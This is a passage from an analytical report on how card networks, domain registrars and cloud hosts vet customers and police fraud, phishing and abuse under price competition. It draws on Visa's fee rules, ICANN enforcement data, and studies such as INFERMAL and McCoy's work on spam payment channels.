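Visa measures results instead of inspecting files. Visa (2024) announced that its Acquirer Monitoring Program would replace five existing programmes and 38 separate procedures for correcting problems. The programme began in April 2025. It covers sales in which the merchant never handles the card, which are mostly online, and uses one ratio, as Visa defines it:

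(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

All three numbers are monthly counts, so a $5 dispute adds as much as a $5,000 one. Visa leaves out disputes that the merchant settles through certain early-resolution services and fraud reports that the merchant rebuts with a specified kind of evidence. The table gives the limits for the United States, Canada, the European Union and Asia-Pacific since April 2026. The fees come from the acquirer Checkout.com's help page, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

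| Level | Ratio | Fee for each fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, at merchants whose own ratio is 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

Each level also requires at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Visa applies the merchant limit only when the acquirer's overall ratio is acceptable. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) also lists an early-warning band for acquirers, from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, which carries no fee. Visa charges no fee for the first breach in any 12 months. In Europe and Asia-Pacific, it also waives the fee for disputes that already incur a separate fee because the merchant failed to authenticate the buyer. Another test covers criminals who try thousands of card numbers to see which ones work.

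An American acquirer that has already used its free breach might have merchants that make 1,000,000 online Visa sales in one month, leading to 3,400 fraud reports and 2,200 disputes. These 5,600 items are 0.56 per cent of sales, so the acquirer owes 5,600 × $4 = $22,400. With 7,200 items, the ratio would have been 0.72 per cent, and the acquirer would have owed $8 for each item from merchants whose own ratio was at least 0.5 per cent. If those merchants accounted for 5,000 of the items, the bill would have been 5,000 × $8 = $40,000.

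Suppose that in the first case a single vitamin shop produced 1,600 of the 5,600 items on 40,000 sales. Without that shop, the acquirer would have had 4,000 items on 960,000 sales, a ratio of 0.42 per cent, and would have owed no fee. The shop sold $2 million of vitamins. If the acquirer keeps 0.5 per cent of that, it earns $10,000 from the shop and would do better to drop it. If it charges a high-risk rate and keeps 3 per cent, it earns $60,000, which more than covers Visa's fee. The fee makes careless vetting expensive, but an acquirer can still profit from keeping a risky merchant that pays a high enough rate.

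The minimum count also exempts some acquirers with high ratios. An acquirer with 100,000 sales and 1,400 fraud reports and disputes has a ratio of 1.4 per cent, twice the excessive level, but owes nothing. A large acquirer can offset a few bad merchants with many good ones, and those merchants will not breach the merchant limit either if each produces fewer than 1,500 reports and disputes a month.

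### Whether Visa gave way

Visa loosened parts of this programme after payment companies and merchants complained. It had already extended the fee-free period to the end of September 2025. Then it changed the calculation, raised the limits and the minimum count, and cut the fees. Visa dates the new limits to 1 June 2025, though some payment companies describe these as 2026 changes. Fees for "above standard" acquirers began in January 2026, and the merchant limit fell from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent in April.

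The old and new limits are hard to compare because Visa changed the calculation. It originally counted fraud reports and disputes unrelated to fraud, such as those over goods that never arrived. It now also counts disputes about fraud, so a purchase counts twice if the cardholder reports it as fraudulent and then disputes it. If Visa had left the limits alone, many acquirers would have exceeded them even if their merchants' conduct had not changed.

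The original limits for acquirers were 0.3 per cent for "above standard" and 0.5 per cent for "excessive". In the table, two invented acquirers each process a million sales, and every cardholder who reports fraud also disputes the charge.

| | Mostly stolen cards | Mostly dissatisfied buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases reported as fraud | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Disputes about other matters | 500 | 4,500 |
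| Original ratio | 0.45% | 0.55% |
| Original level | Above standard | Excessive |
| Revised ratio | 0.85% | 0.65% |
| Revised level | Excessive | Above standard |

The revision is harsher on acquirers whose merchants attract stolen cards, but more lenient when merchants disappoint or trick their customers. Stolen cards are often used at honest shops, whereas a merchant who takes money and ships nothing produces the kind of dispute that now counts for relatively less. The revision therefore seems to modestly weaken the safeguard against crooked merchants, although deceived buyers sometimes report the charge as fraud. The effect of the lower fees is harder to judge because a purchase that counts twice may also incur two fees.

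Visa kept charging and went ahead with the lower merchant limit, so this was not the erosion pessimists predict, in which a rule remains on paper while firms stop obeying it. But Visa wrote the original limits itself and moved them when its customers objected, so it was open to persuasion even though no acquirer had a vote. If Visa published how many acquirers would have breached each version of the limits, outsiders could tell how much it conceded.

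Mastercard has meanwhile become stricter. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* describes rules on "scam merchants" that took full effect on 24 July 2026. Before a new merchant takes its first payment, the acquirer must scan its website and look for signs that it is processing payments for someone else. After that, the acquirer has 72 hours to investigate any warning sign, such as a sharp fall in the share of payments that issuing banks approve.

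### Buying pills to find the bank

Outside researchers have tested whether penalties on acquirers deprive illegal merchants of card payments. For its 2011 study, McCoy's group placed orders on websites advertised in spam emails and asked the issuing banks which acquirers had received the money. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam. The group argued that cutting off payment was the best way to disrupt spammers. A spammer can replace a suspended web address in minutes for a few dollars, but one who loses a bank may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and spend weeks finding another.

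McCoy and colleagues then followed 40 sales programmes for more than two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 went through, and obtained records of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made against the merchants' accounts. Visa tightened its rules during the study. From June 2011 it required acquirers taking on new high-risk online merchants to have, among other things, $100 million in equity capital.

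The software sellers fared worst. Most of them used four banks until November 2011, when a large software company began a systematic campaign of test purchases and complaints. The sellers then moved to eleven new banks, including Wells Fargo, Chase and Santander, and many could no longer take payments reliably. One programme accepted one of the researchers' orders and refused 24. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the campaign decimated counterfeit software sales by credit card. A banking crisis at about the same time affected a Latvian bank that some of the sellers used, which may explain part of the initial disruption but not the refusals that continued for months.

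Medicine sellers faced less careful campaigns and adapted better. In February 2011 six of the biggest programmes moved together from one bank in Azerbaijan to another, and later that year to a third in the same city. Others went to banks in Georgia, Mauritius and China. One bank's refusal evidently did little to stop programmes that could move to another bank nearby. Still, some programmes closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer of their customers completed an order.

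The difference between the two groups suggests that persistent complaints mattered a great deal. A brand owner that kept buying from the sellers and complaining followed them from bank to bank, so a new account was soon as vulnerable as the old one. Brand owners also had a motive that the acquirer and the network lacked, because each counterfeit copy competed with their own products. Victims of telephone fraud are scattered individuals who cannot run such a campaign. The banks whose numbers fraudsters imitate are the closest equivalent to the brand owners.

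McCoy (2016) told a security conference that rogue payment processors had eventually built systems to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. Some refusals in the earlier study may have been caused by such blocking, which would make the campaigns look more effective than they were. The processors also shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Competing criminals could maintain this shared vetting scheme because a processor that admitted the wrong customer bore the harm itself.

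### Merchants behind other merchants

A merchant who cannot get an account can run sales through the account of a shop that the acquirer has approved, a practice known as factoring or transaction laundering. The acquirer might see payments for garden furniture when the buyers have ordered pills. McCoy and colleagues describe an extreme form in which a criminal sales agent registers a batch of shell companies with one or more banks and sells illegal merchants access to the companies' accounts. This may be how counterfeit software sellers reached some of the large Western banks. The acquirer pays the penalty if the network finds out, but the business it vetted exists mainly on paper.

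Merchants can also lie about what they sell. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) notes that merchants usually report their own category, so a risky business can claim a safer one to pay lower fees, and an illegal gambling site can pose as an ordinary shop. The paper proposes identifying the real category from the merchant's pattern of transactions, which is much harder to fake than an entry on a form. Acquirers can also inspect the website or make a test purchase.

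In Brazil, Mastercard runs a programme against false merchant categories in which issuing banks can report a suspect merchant. If the report is wrong, the bank owes 25,000 reais. If it is right, the acquirer owes at most 10,000 reais for a first violation involving less than 5 million reais of sales. The bank may also recover fees that the false category cost it, but unless those fees are substantial, it has more to lose from a mistaken report than the acquirer has from a careless approval. Premise 3 remains strongest where networks rely on others to notice false categories and charge them for mistaken reports.

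Sellers can also manage the numbers that networks watch. A study of fake antivirus programs, cited by McCoy and colleagues, reported that the programs' operators handled refund requests to keep chargebacks just under the level that would trigger scrutiny. Visa's ratio leaves out disputes that merchants settle early, so a dishonest merchant can keep its ratio down by refunding the customers who complain, while keeping the money of those who don't notice.

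The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that some payment firms handled payments for scams even though they had not been deceived. First Data, one of the largest processors in the world, agreed in 2020 to pay $40.2 million to settle charges that it had ignored warnings about a sales agent who was laundering payments for scams. BlueSnap agreed in 2024 to pay $10 million over payments for a telemarketing scheme that sold bogus debt relief, and Paddle, a British company, agreed in 2025 to pay $5 million over payments for deceptive technical support. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

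All three firms worked between the merchants and the acquiring banks. A network can fine only the acquirer, which has to pass the pressure down by contract. A sales agent on commission earns money from every merchant who is approved, so the agent may seek out merchants the bank would refuse. The First Data settlement was about 200 times as large as Mastercard's full charge for one illegal merchant, so the regulator's penalty can matter more than the network's for a large processor. But the regulator has to find the misconduct and build a case, while Visa bills every month.

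### Other networks and other ways to pay

The card networks have a partial answer to Premise 2. A merchant dropped by one acquirer can apply to hundreds of others, but they are bound by the same rules, search the same list and face similar penalties. American Express acquirers also report merchants to that list, MATCH, so it extends beyond Mastercard's network. Some acquirers will still accept the risk for a high enough fee, and the banks in Azerbaijan and Mauritius showed that a few of these can serve a whole illegal trade.

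Competition between networks could in theory weaken the rules, because an acquirer might steer merchants toward the more lenient network. The researchers made all their purchases with Visa cards, partly because only a small minority of the medicine and software sellers accepted Mastercard at any given time. They could not fully explain why, but the pattern suggests that illegal merchants gathered where accounts were easier to get. Visa then tightened its rules on medicines instead of keeping the business. An acquirer usually has to offer both networks to attract ordinary shops, so it cannot escape the stricter network's rules by favouring the other.

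Other payment methods are a more serious gap. Seamless Chex, a payment processor, advises merchants approaching Visa's limits to move some of their sales to direct bank transfers. A merchant that moves its most troublesome customers this way lowers its Visa ratio without treating anyone better, so Visa's figures would show an improvement when the problem had only moved. Buyers may end up worse off, because non-delivery alone is generally not grounds for reversing a bank payment.

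Moving away from cards was costly in 2012, when one large online pharmacy took more than 95 per cent of its revenue through card networks. Shoppers in many countries can now pay online by instant bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, so a merchant that loses its card account has more alternatives than the pharmacies had. These methods suit some frauds better than others. A scammer who has already persuaded a victim to send money can ask for cryptocurrency, but an unknown shop that asks for it at the checkout will lose many buyers who would have used a card.

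## Domain registrars: a contract duty to act on abuse in a market that competes on price

A phisher can buy a domain name for less than a dollar, use it for an hour and abandon it. Registrars sell these names under a contract with ICANN. Since April 2024, the contract has required them to act on good evidence that a customer is using a name for phishing or similar abuse, but it does not require them to find out who the customer is before the sale.

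### How registrars compete

A company called a registry runs each domain ending, such as .com or .top, and sells names wholesale to registrars. To be accredited as a registrar, a company must satisfy ICANN that it has enough money, technical skill and business experience, then sign the contract and pay fees. ICANN has about 3,000 accredited registrars, but one owner can hold hundreds of accreditations, so there are far fewer independent competitors. The contract covers generic endings such as .com, which account for 63 per cent of registered names. National registries set their own rules for country endings such as Denmark's .dk.

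A .com name is the same product whoever sells it, so registrars compete hard on price. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, found retail prices as low as $0.49 for some domain endings. In 2025 Verisign, the registry for .com, ran a discount programme, and some registrars sold .com names for less than half the usual wholesale price of $10.26. They can afford this because some customers later renew at the full price or buy hosting and email. Many registrars also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software search for names, buy them and sometimes open accounts. Some offer bulk discounts, and some sell through resellers.

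Thin margins change how Premise 1 works. Suppose a registrar earns 50 cents on each name and pays $1 to check each new customer's identity document. It loses 50 cents on an honest customer who buys one name, at least until renewal. A criminal who wants 10,000 names would bring in $5,000, which the registrar loses if the check leads it to refuse the sale.

Criminals rarely renew, and Rose and Aaron call them perhaps the lowest-margin customers in the market, but they buy constantly and in volume. They also seem to pay with real money rather than stolen cards. If most of them used stolen cards, registrars would cancel many new names during the short period when registries and ICANN refund their fees, but such cancellations appear to be far below the level at which penalties begin. A registrar therefore has less reason than a card acquirer to fear that a bad customer will cost it money later.

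### The duty to act, and what it leaves out

Before 2024 the contract expected registrars to deal with abuse complaints but did not clearly define what they had to do or how fast. Changing it required the registrars' consent. EuroDNS's *ICANN's fight against DNS abuse*, a registrar's account of the negotiations, put the threshold at 90 per cent of registrars. In the vote, 94 per cent approved the amendments, which took effect for all registrars on 5 April 2024. Because competitors had agreed to a common duty, registrars had one less reason not to act on abuse, the fear of being the only firm that suspends customers.

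The amendments cover five kinds of abuse: phishing, malicious software, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people from a real site to a fake one), and spam that delivers any of the other four. A registrar that has "actionable evidence" of such abuse must promptly take appropriate action to stop or disrupt it, usually by suspending the name. If criminals have hacked a customer's website, suspension would punish the victim, so the registrar may ask the customer to repair the site instead. Non-commercial groups wanted a narrow list because a broader one might reach lawful speech, according to CircleID's *Looking Ahead ICANN's Upcoming Policy on DNS Abuse Mitigation*.

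A registrar's duty to act on abuse applies almost entirely after it has sold the domain name. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, registrars have 15 days to validate and verify a new customer's contact details. ICANN's enforcement staff said in 2023 that ICANN's agreements did not limit bulk registration and that the staff did not track it. A registrar that suspends one name also doesn't have to check the same customer's other names.

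Phishers can finish a campaign two weeks before the deadline for checking a telephone number. The phishing names studied in *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), which ICANN funded, stayed up for only about an hour on average after a blocklist reported them. DNSRF, a research foundation that tracks how quickly registrars respond, considers the first 24 hours the key period because most criminals have abandoned a name by then.

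### Two years of enforcement

ICANN's figures on investigations under the new rules are cumulative. The six-month figures come from its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025), and the first-year count of investigations comes from its *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025). The number of names for that year comes from *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, by SIDN, the Dutch registry. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) gives the two-year totals from an ICANN update of June 2026.

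| Time since 5 April 2024 | Investigations opened | Names dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 192 | Over 2,700 suspended |
| One year | 330 | Over 4,000 disabled |
| Two years | Nearly 530 | Over 25,000 mitigated |

The total of 530 is consistent with ICANN's monthly records. ICANN (2026) lists 201 first letters to registrars about phishing between May 2025 and April 2026, close to the 200 investigations that the table implies for the second year. ICANN closed 190 phishing cases in the same 12 months. The registrar had suspended the domain name in 123 of them and did not have enough evidence to act in 46.

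Formal punishment for abuse is rare. In the first six months ICANN sent one breach notice to a registrar and one to a registry. Its records for May 2025 to April 2026 show breach notices to registrars for abuse only in July 2025. They list one under each of four kinds of abuse, but these may all be the same notice. ICANN suspended or terminated no registrar for abuse in those 12 months. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, but *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) attributes them mainly to unpaid fees, along with missing information and documents. The telephone industry's signing authority has likewise excluded many providers over money and very few over conduct.

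Premise 4 applies in part. ICANN does not sell names, so it has no customers to lose by punishing a registrar. But it collects a fee on registrations, including those that criminals make, and its procedure ends in suspension and termination, which would also disrupt a registrar's honest customers.

The complaints are another limit, since ICANN found 93.8 per cent of them invalid in April 2026. Phishing complaints most often fail because the sender doesn't show that they first reported the name to the registrar. On average, about 140 phishing complaints a month arrive after the registrar has already suspended the name, which is mild evidence that registrars often act without prompting from ICANN.

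ICANN's favourite example of success is .top, a domain ending with a long history of abuse. ICANN took action against the registry, which then built new systems and dealt with hundreds of thousands of names. In June 2025, ICANN reported a "marked reduction" in abuse. Yet Rose and Aaron found that blocklists had flagged 1.79 million of the .top names registered in 2025, more than a third of that year's new .top names. Abuse may have fallen from an even higher level, or it may have returned after the case closed. Monthly counts from a single set of blocklists would show which.

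### How many new names go to criminals

Rose and Aaron compared all 85 million generic names registered in 2025 with lists of dangerous sites that security companies publish for others to block. By May 2026 the lists contained 8.5 million of the names, or 10 per cent. ICANN's two-year total of 25,000 names is about 0.3 per cent of that one-year figure, although it leaves out names that registrars suspended on their own initiative.

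The study's higher estimate, 20 per cent, is a projection. Rose and Aaron expect the lists to reach 10.1 million names by the end of 2026, because some criminals leave names unused for months to avoid suspicion. They also apply a finding by ICANN's researchers that for every three listed names, about two more from the same batch are on no list. That gives 10.1 million × 5/3, or about 16.8 million.

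One critic, karl (2026), wrote on an ICANN mailing list that a blocklist entry is hearsay and does not prove that a name is malicious. Some of the data supports this. One customer of the registrar Key-Systems bought at least 350,000 .bond names, apparently for an advertising network that other people then used to spread malware. Several sponsors of the study also sell or supply blocklists. But errors in the lists can hardly explain the differences between registrars.

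| Registrar | New generic names, 2025 | Blocklisted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| NameCheap | 10,204,514 | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3,028,042 | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| GMO | 7,291,336 | 244,060 | 3.3% |
| NiceNIC | 180,404 | 157,970 | 87.6% |

The top five registrars sold half of all the blocklisted names. NiceNIC, whose article reports ICANN's two-year totals and endorses "responsible, evidence-based" handling of abuse, has the highest share of any registrar in the study.

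The figures are evidence against a simple version of the pessimists' argument. GoDaddy, the largest seller, faces the same price competition and keeps its share of flagged names below 5 per cent, as does .xyz, a domain ending that sold 7.2 million names in the year. But criminals do not need every registrar to be careless, and Gname alone sold nearly a million names that blocklists later flagged.

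### What attracts a phisher to a registrar

In the INFERMAL study, Nosyk and colleagues asked which registrar features are associated with more phishing. They started with 534,000 phishing links from three blocklists, covering August 2023 to January 2024, and removed hacked websites and names on shared services. To be sure that criminals had registered the remaining names, they kept only those that were less than 90 days old when blocklisted and that the registrar or registry then suspended within a month. They could match 14,474 names, sold by 31 registrars, to daily data on prices and services.

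The researchers also tested the registrars' checks by trying to open accounts with malformed email addresses, impossible telephone numbers and incomplete postcodes, and to add brand names such as "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket. All 31 registrars rejected the bad email address, but only six confirmed that a telephone number worked. Two blocked the brand names. Another suggested the Facebook name with the ending .company for a "secure and official login page for Facebook users".

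The main statistical model estimates how many phishing names each combination of registrar and ending attracts:

log(expected phishing names) = b₀ + b₁ × discount + b₂ × price + … 

Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra dollar of discount multiplies the expected number of phishing names by e^b₁. The estimate of b₁ is 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so a $1 discount goes with 49 per cent more phishing names and a $2 discount with about 120 per cent more. The table lists the main results, each with the other features held constant.

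| Feature | Phishing names |
|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Registration price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| API for buying names or opening accounts | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Bank transfer accepted | 74% fewer |
| Email or telephone checked before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Free security certificate | 81% fewer |

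The 49 per cent figure is the effect of a $1 discount, but it is often misquoted. The study's own abstract applies it to each dollar off "registration fees", and Rose and Aaron repeat it as the effect of a lower price. A price that is $1 lower is associated with an increase of only 6.6 per cent.

These results are the most direct measure in the four industries of how competition works against vetting. The evidence from telephones and cards about where refused customers go comes mostly from complaints, enforcement cases and small samples. Here thousands of criminals chose among sellers of nearly the same product, so the researchers could compare what registrars offer to win business with the checks that lose them business. Registrars that offered discounts and automation had more criminal customers, and those that ran checks before purchase had fewer. The study does not show that any registrar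 dropped a check because a rival had none. The garage study in New York came closer to showing this, because it measured how leniency changed with the number of competitors nearby.

The model's largest weakness may be that none of its 14 variables measures how much a registrar sells. A popular registrar will have more names of every kind, including phishing names. If popular registrars tend to offer APIs, the model attributes some of the effect of size to the API. About 16 of the 31 registrars had a free API, so the 401 per cent figure comes from comparing two small groups. The result for security certificates is also doubtful, since phishers have little reason to avoid a free one. It probably reflects something else about the registrars that provide them.

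The finding that quick suspension hardly deters phishers has a subtler problem, because the sample contains only names that a registrar or registry suspended within a month. A registrar that ignores reports contributes few names, however many phishers it serves, so the study can't easily show whether phishers prefer registrars that never suspend anyone.

The researchers partly dealt with the problem of size by separately comparing the phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones, sampled according to registrars' market shares. The effects were smaller in this comparison. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by only 1.3 per cent, and restrictions on who may register lowered them by 19 per cent. Price, payment methods and speed of suspension made no significant difference. So cheap names attract honest buyers about as strongly as criminals, and a registrar that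 raised its prices to deter phishers would lose honest customers too.

ICANN responded to some of the debate about the study in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), stressing that the 401 per cent is a correlation and that the data records what a registrar offers, not what each buyer used. It added that phishing names had cost $4.71 on average and harmless ones $8.62. But ICANN also wrote that checks "did not appear to deter legitimate registrants", which goes further than the evidence. The 19 per cent figure compares criminals with honest buyers and does not measure how many of either gave up. A rule that cut honest sales by half and criminal sales by 60 per cent would produce about the same figure. Nosyk and colleagues themselves warn that strict registration may put off honest customers who want a quick purchase.

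The 63 per cent in the main model also combines 14 kinds of restriction, which can include rules that reserve a domain ending for one region or profession, so it does not isolate the effect of identity checks. The 70 per cent for checking an email address or telephone number before purchase is easier to interpret. This check is weak because criminals can get disposable addresses and numbers, but it still seems to discourage some of them.

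### China, Denmark and a sanctioned customer

National registries can impose identity checks on a whole domain ending at once, which makes it possible to test whether abusers move elsewhere. In late 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, began to demand formal documents from people registering .cn names. It also raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. A 2011 study by Liu and others, cited by Nosyk and colleagues, found that the number of spam domains under .cn fell significantly and that the spammers switched to other endings.

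Much of the abuse therefore moved, and the Chinese rule protected .cn more than it protected the recipients of spam. Moving may still have raised the spammers' costs, since few endings can have been cheaper than 15 cents. The document rule and the price change came too close together to tell which drove the spammers away. The effect on .cn did not last either. A criminal can satisfy a document rule with someone else's documents, and ICANN reports that .cn is among the most abused endings even though it still requires identity checks. ICANN blames the quality of implementation and the wider setting.

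Denmark's registry also checks the identity of its customers, and .dk has little abuse. This supports the view that a well-run check keeps criminals out of an ending, but it does not show that they gave up. Many registrars sell hundreds of endings, so a phisher who is refused a .dk name may be able to buy a .top name from the same website. So q, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that a refusal really stops the customer, stays close to zero when only one ending is strict.

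American sanctions are a harder test because they oblige every American company to refuse the same customer. On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned FUNNULL, a company whose network hosted investment scams and phishing sites, and the FBI published more than 332,000 domain names linked to it. FUNNULL went on to register thousands more .loan names, including large sets at registrars based in the United States, so it did not need to move to a laxer country. A duty to refuse a customer has little effect on a seller that does not check who its customers are.

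### Voluntary programmes

Some companies went beyond the contract before it changed. In 2019 a group that included the registrars GoDaddy, Tucows and Namecheap, and the registry for .org, adopted the DNS Abuse Framework. It defined the five kinds of abuse that the contract now uses and set out when members should act. A voluntary code can matter even if it cannot bind outsiders, in this case by serving as a draft of the later rule.

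Blocklists flagged 3 per cent of the names that Tucows sold in 2025, under 5 per cent of GoDaddy's and about 8 per cent of Namecheap's, compared with 10 per cent across the market. These firms may already have been careful before they signed the framework. The framework's registries have a worse record. Afilias, another founder, is now part of Identity Digital, which runs 12 of the 20 domain endings with the highest share of blocklisted names.

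The NetBeacon Institute provides shared tools. One service passes reports of abuse to the right registrar. Another measures abuse across the industry, which makes careless sellers easier to see and so weakens Premise 3. But when Nosyk and colleagues used the reporting service for 768 phishing names, those names stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for names they did not report, possibly because registrars were already watching the same blocklists.

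Registrars can also agree to act on reports from a specialist, often called a trusted notifier. In 2010 the registrar eNom began to take down illegal online pharmacies identified by LegitScript, a company that checks pharmacies. The registrar can rely on the notifier's evidence instead of judging each report from scratch, but the arrangement covers only the registrars that join and the subject the notifier knows.

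Individual registrars have also tightened their own sales tools. GoDaddy now limits part of its API to customers with at least 50 domains. Porkbun accepted cryptocurrency but warned buyers that it might verify their identity. It sold only a small fraction of the phishing domains in the INFERMAL data.

### Checking a flagged customer's other names

ICANN is starting to act without waiting for complaints. In July 2025 it began an audit of the registrars with the highest concentration of reported abuse, and it was still reviewing their answers in April 2026. Later that month it presented a plan for regular reviews, described in its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026). Each quarter ICANN would score registrars and registries on abuse levels, response speed and past conduct, then investigate the five to seven with the worst scores. It would judge success partly by whether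 those scores improved over the next two quarters.

Twenty to 28 reviews a year could be enough to cover 3,000 accreditations because abuse is so concentrated. Ten corporate families sold nearly three-quarters of the names blocklisted in 2025. A careless large registrar, which now has a very low chance of being detected, would almost certainly be caught. The penalty would remain uncertain, since ICANN has yet to show that it will terminate a big registrar for abuse.

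A separate working group is drafting a duty to check associated names. If a registrar gets actionable evidence against one name, it would have to look promptly for others the same customer controls, using account details, technical links and patterns of behaviour. The group expects to publish its first report by February 2027.

Rose and Aaron's case studies suggest how much this could catch. At the registrar Chengdu West, someone registered 442 names made of "teleg", four random letters and the ending .pink, to steal Telegram users' passwords. Blocklists caught 77 of them, and the researchers found nearly all the rest by searching for the pattern. After several months, only 34 had been suspended. The registrar could have linked the names much more easily using its payment and account records.

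Registrars have resisted rules on sales more than rules on proven abuse. After consulting registrars and registries, a team from ICANN's policy council concluded in 2023 that a common policy on bulk registration was premature. Nobody had clearly defined "bulk", and the team thought other customer checks were better at finding abuse. The council has since accepted that unrestricted API access for new customers needs a policy, but has put that work off until the group on associated names makes progress. NiceNIC argues that a mistaken suspension can shut down a business's email, website and payments, so registrars should not treat unsupported complaints as proof. A duty to check associated names would make such mistakes more harmful, because one wrong report could affect all of a customer's domains. Non-commercial groups also had concerns, and the council revised the working group's instructions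 to address them.

The draft also limits the check to information that is reasonably accessible to the registrar. FUNNULL has already registered domains in a way that would avoid such a limit. In September 2024 it registered 00035.pink to 00043.pink at one registrar, then spread 00044.pink to 00099.pink across three. Each registrar could have found its own part of the series, but would have had no duty to warn the others.

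## Cloud abuse teams: vetting without a shared standard

Cloud companies have no equivalent of the contract that registrars share, so each company decides whom to admit, what counts as abuse and when to cut a customer off. Its abuse team carries out those decisions.

### What an abuse team does

The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG, 2015) published vetting recommendations with a trade association, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. It advises hosts, which rent out servers or space for websites, to give each applicant a fraud score, reject those who score badly and personally contact any who look suspicious. It also recommends limiting what new customers can do, such as how many servers they can create, and raising the limits for those who show a credible need. Hosts would reserve the widest access for customers who have stayed more than a year and answer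 the host's enquiries.

A host can also test an applicant's contact and payment details. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide for internet providers by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, suggests a one-cent payment to confirm banking details. It also suggests making the applicant send a code to the provider, because some criminals use telephone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them.

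A working payment card is weak evidence that a customer is legitimate. According to Spamhaus's *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012), abusers look for cheap hosting with automated sign-up and usually pay with stolen cards or hijacked PayPal accounts, since they expect to lose the account quickly. A host that accepts a stolen card will probably have to return the money, so it has a reason to check payments. Registrars seem to lack this incentive.

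Most of the work comes after the customer joins. Software scans the network and watches for unusual traffic or outgoing spam, and outsiders send complaints by email or web form. M3AAWG ranks child exploitation as critical, attacks that flood other networks as high priority, phishing as medium and spam as low. If a bank reports a fake login page, the abuse team confirms that the page exists, tells the customer and gives them time to remove it. If the customer does nothing, the host suspends the service, and if the abuse continues, it closes the account. A customer who signed up fraudulently gets no warning and no chance to retrieve data.

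The recommendations let a suspended customer contact the host but include no appeal to anyone outside the company. M3AAWG advises hosts to consider an account's size and age, as well as the number and type of offences, when deciding whether to close it. A host that follows this advice will presumably tolerate more from a large customer than from a small one, so the industry's own idea of good practice reflects Premise 1, that refusal costs the refuser.

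Vetting at sign-up can prevent only some of the abuse in this industry. A new customer rents an empty machine and has not yet done anything the host could judge. Many abusive accounts belong to honest customers. M3AAWG attributes phishing pages mainly to criminals who break into websites that run outdated software, and identity checks would not have screened out those websites' owners. On many kinds of rented server, the customer controls all the software, so the host sees little besides traffic.

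### What cloud companies share

M3AAWG mainly produces best-practice documents, shared information and training, although its structure resembles that of an industry vetting consortium. It dates from 2004 and has more than 250 members, including cloud companies, internet providers, security firms and government bodies (Leiba and Gondwana, 2025, *M3AAWG Liaison Summary*). A board must accept each applicant, who then pays dues, according to the group's application form. M3AAWG acknowledges in its 2015 recommendations that not every host will follow all of them, and the document sets no penalty for a host that follows none. The board also approved a conduct policy on harassment and inappropriate language among participants (M3AAWG, 2026).

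Cloud companies also use shared data on abuse. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software, publishes free lists of the networks responsible, and other organisations offer similar data. M3AAWG advises hosts to prioritise complaints from reporters they trust. These arrangements help a host find abuse that has already begun. The lists name networks and addresses, so they don't show whether a rival has just expelled an applicant. M3AAWG tells each host to keep records of the fraudulent accounts it has closed, but provides no way to pool them.

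Cloud companies appear to have no common list of refused customers, admission rule or penalty. The 2025 government guide, to which Amazon Web Services contributed, urges internet providers to agree on a code of conduct, write it into their contracts and start identifying their customers, which it would hardly do if a binding code existed. The US Commerce Department has proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, as *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains, but these would be a government requirement rather than a standard the companies agreed among themselves.

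The cloud industry therefore can't show whether a consortium survives competition, because it has no shared rule for members to keep or break. It does provide a baseline for how much competing firms do when nobody obliges them to meet a common standard, and for how easily the customers they expel find another host.

### How quickly hosts act on a complaint

For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting firms and web agencies in 11 countries about the security reports they receive. Nearly all said they would remove phishing pages, malicious software or illegal material once they had evidence. Few looked for abuse themselves. They monitored their machines to keep the service running, so a criminal customer who used little computing power could go unnoticed.

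Interviewees linked this passivity to price. An employee at one large firm described a "bajillion" tickets a day. At another, about 50 people in one business unit served hundreds of thousands of customers. Staff said that low fees did not pay for careful work on each case, and Stivala and colleagues conclude that hiring more abuse staff would mean raising prices when customers are very sensitive to price. Here Premise 1 works through a different cost, that of investigating customers. A host with thin margins saves money by not looking, even if it never knowingly keeps a criminal.

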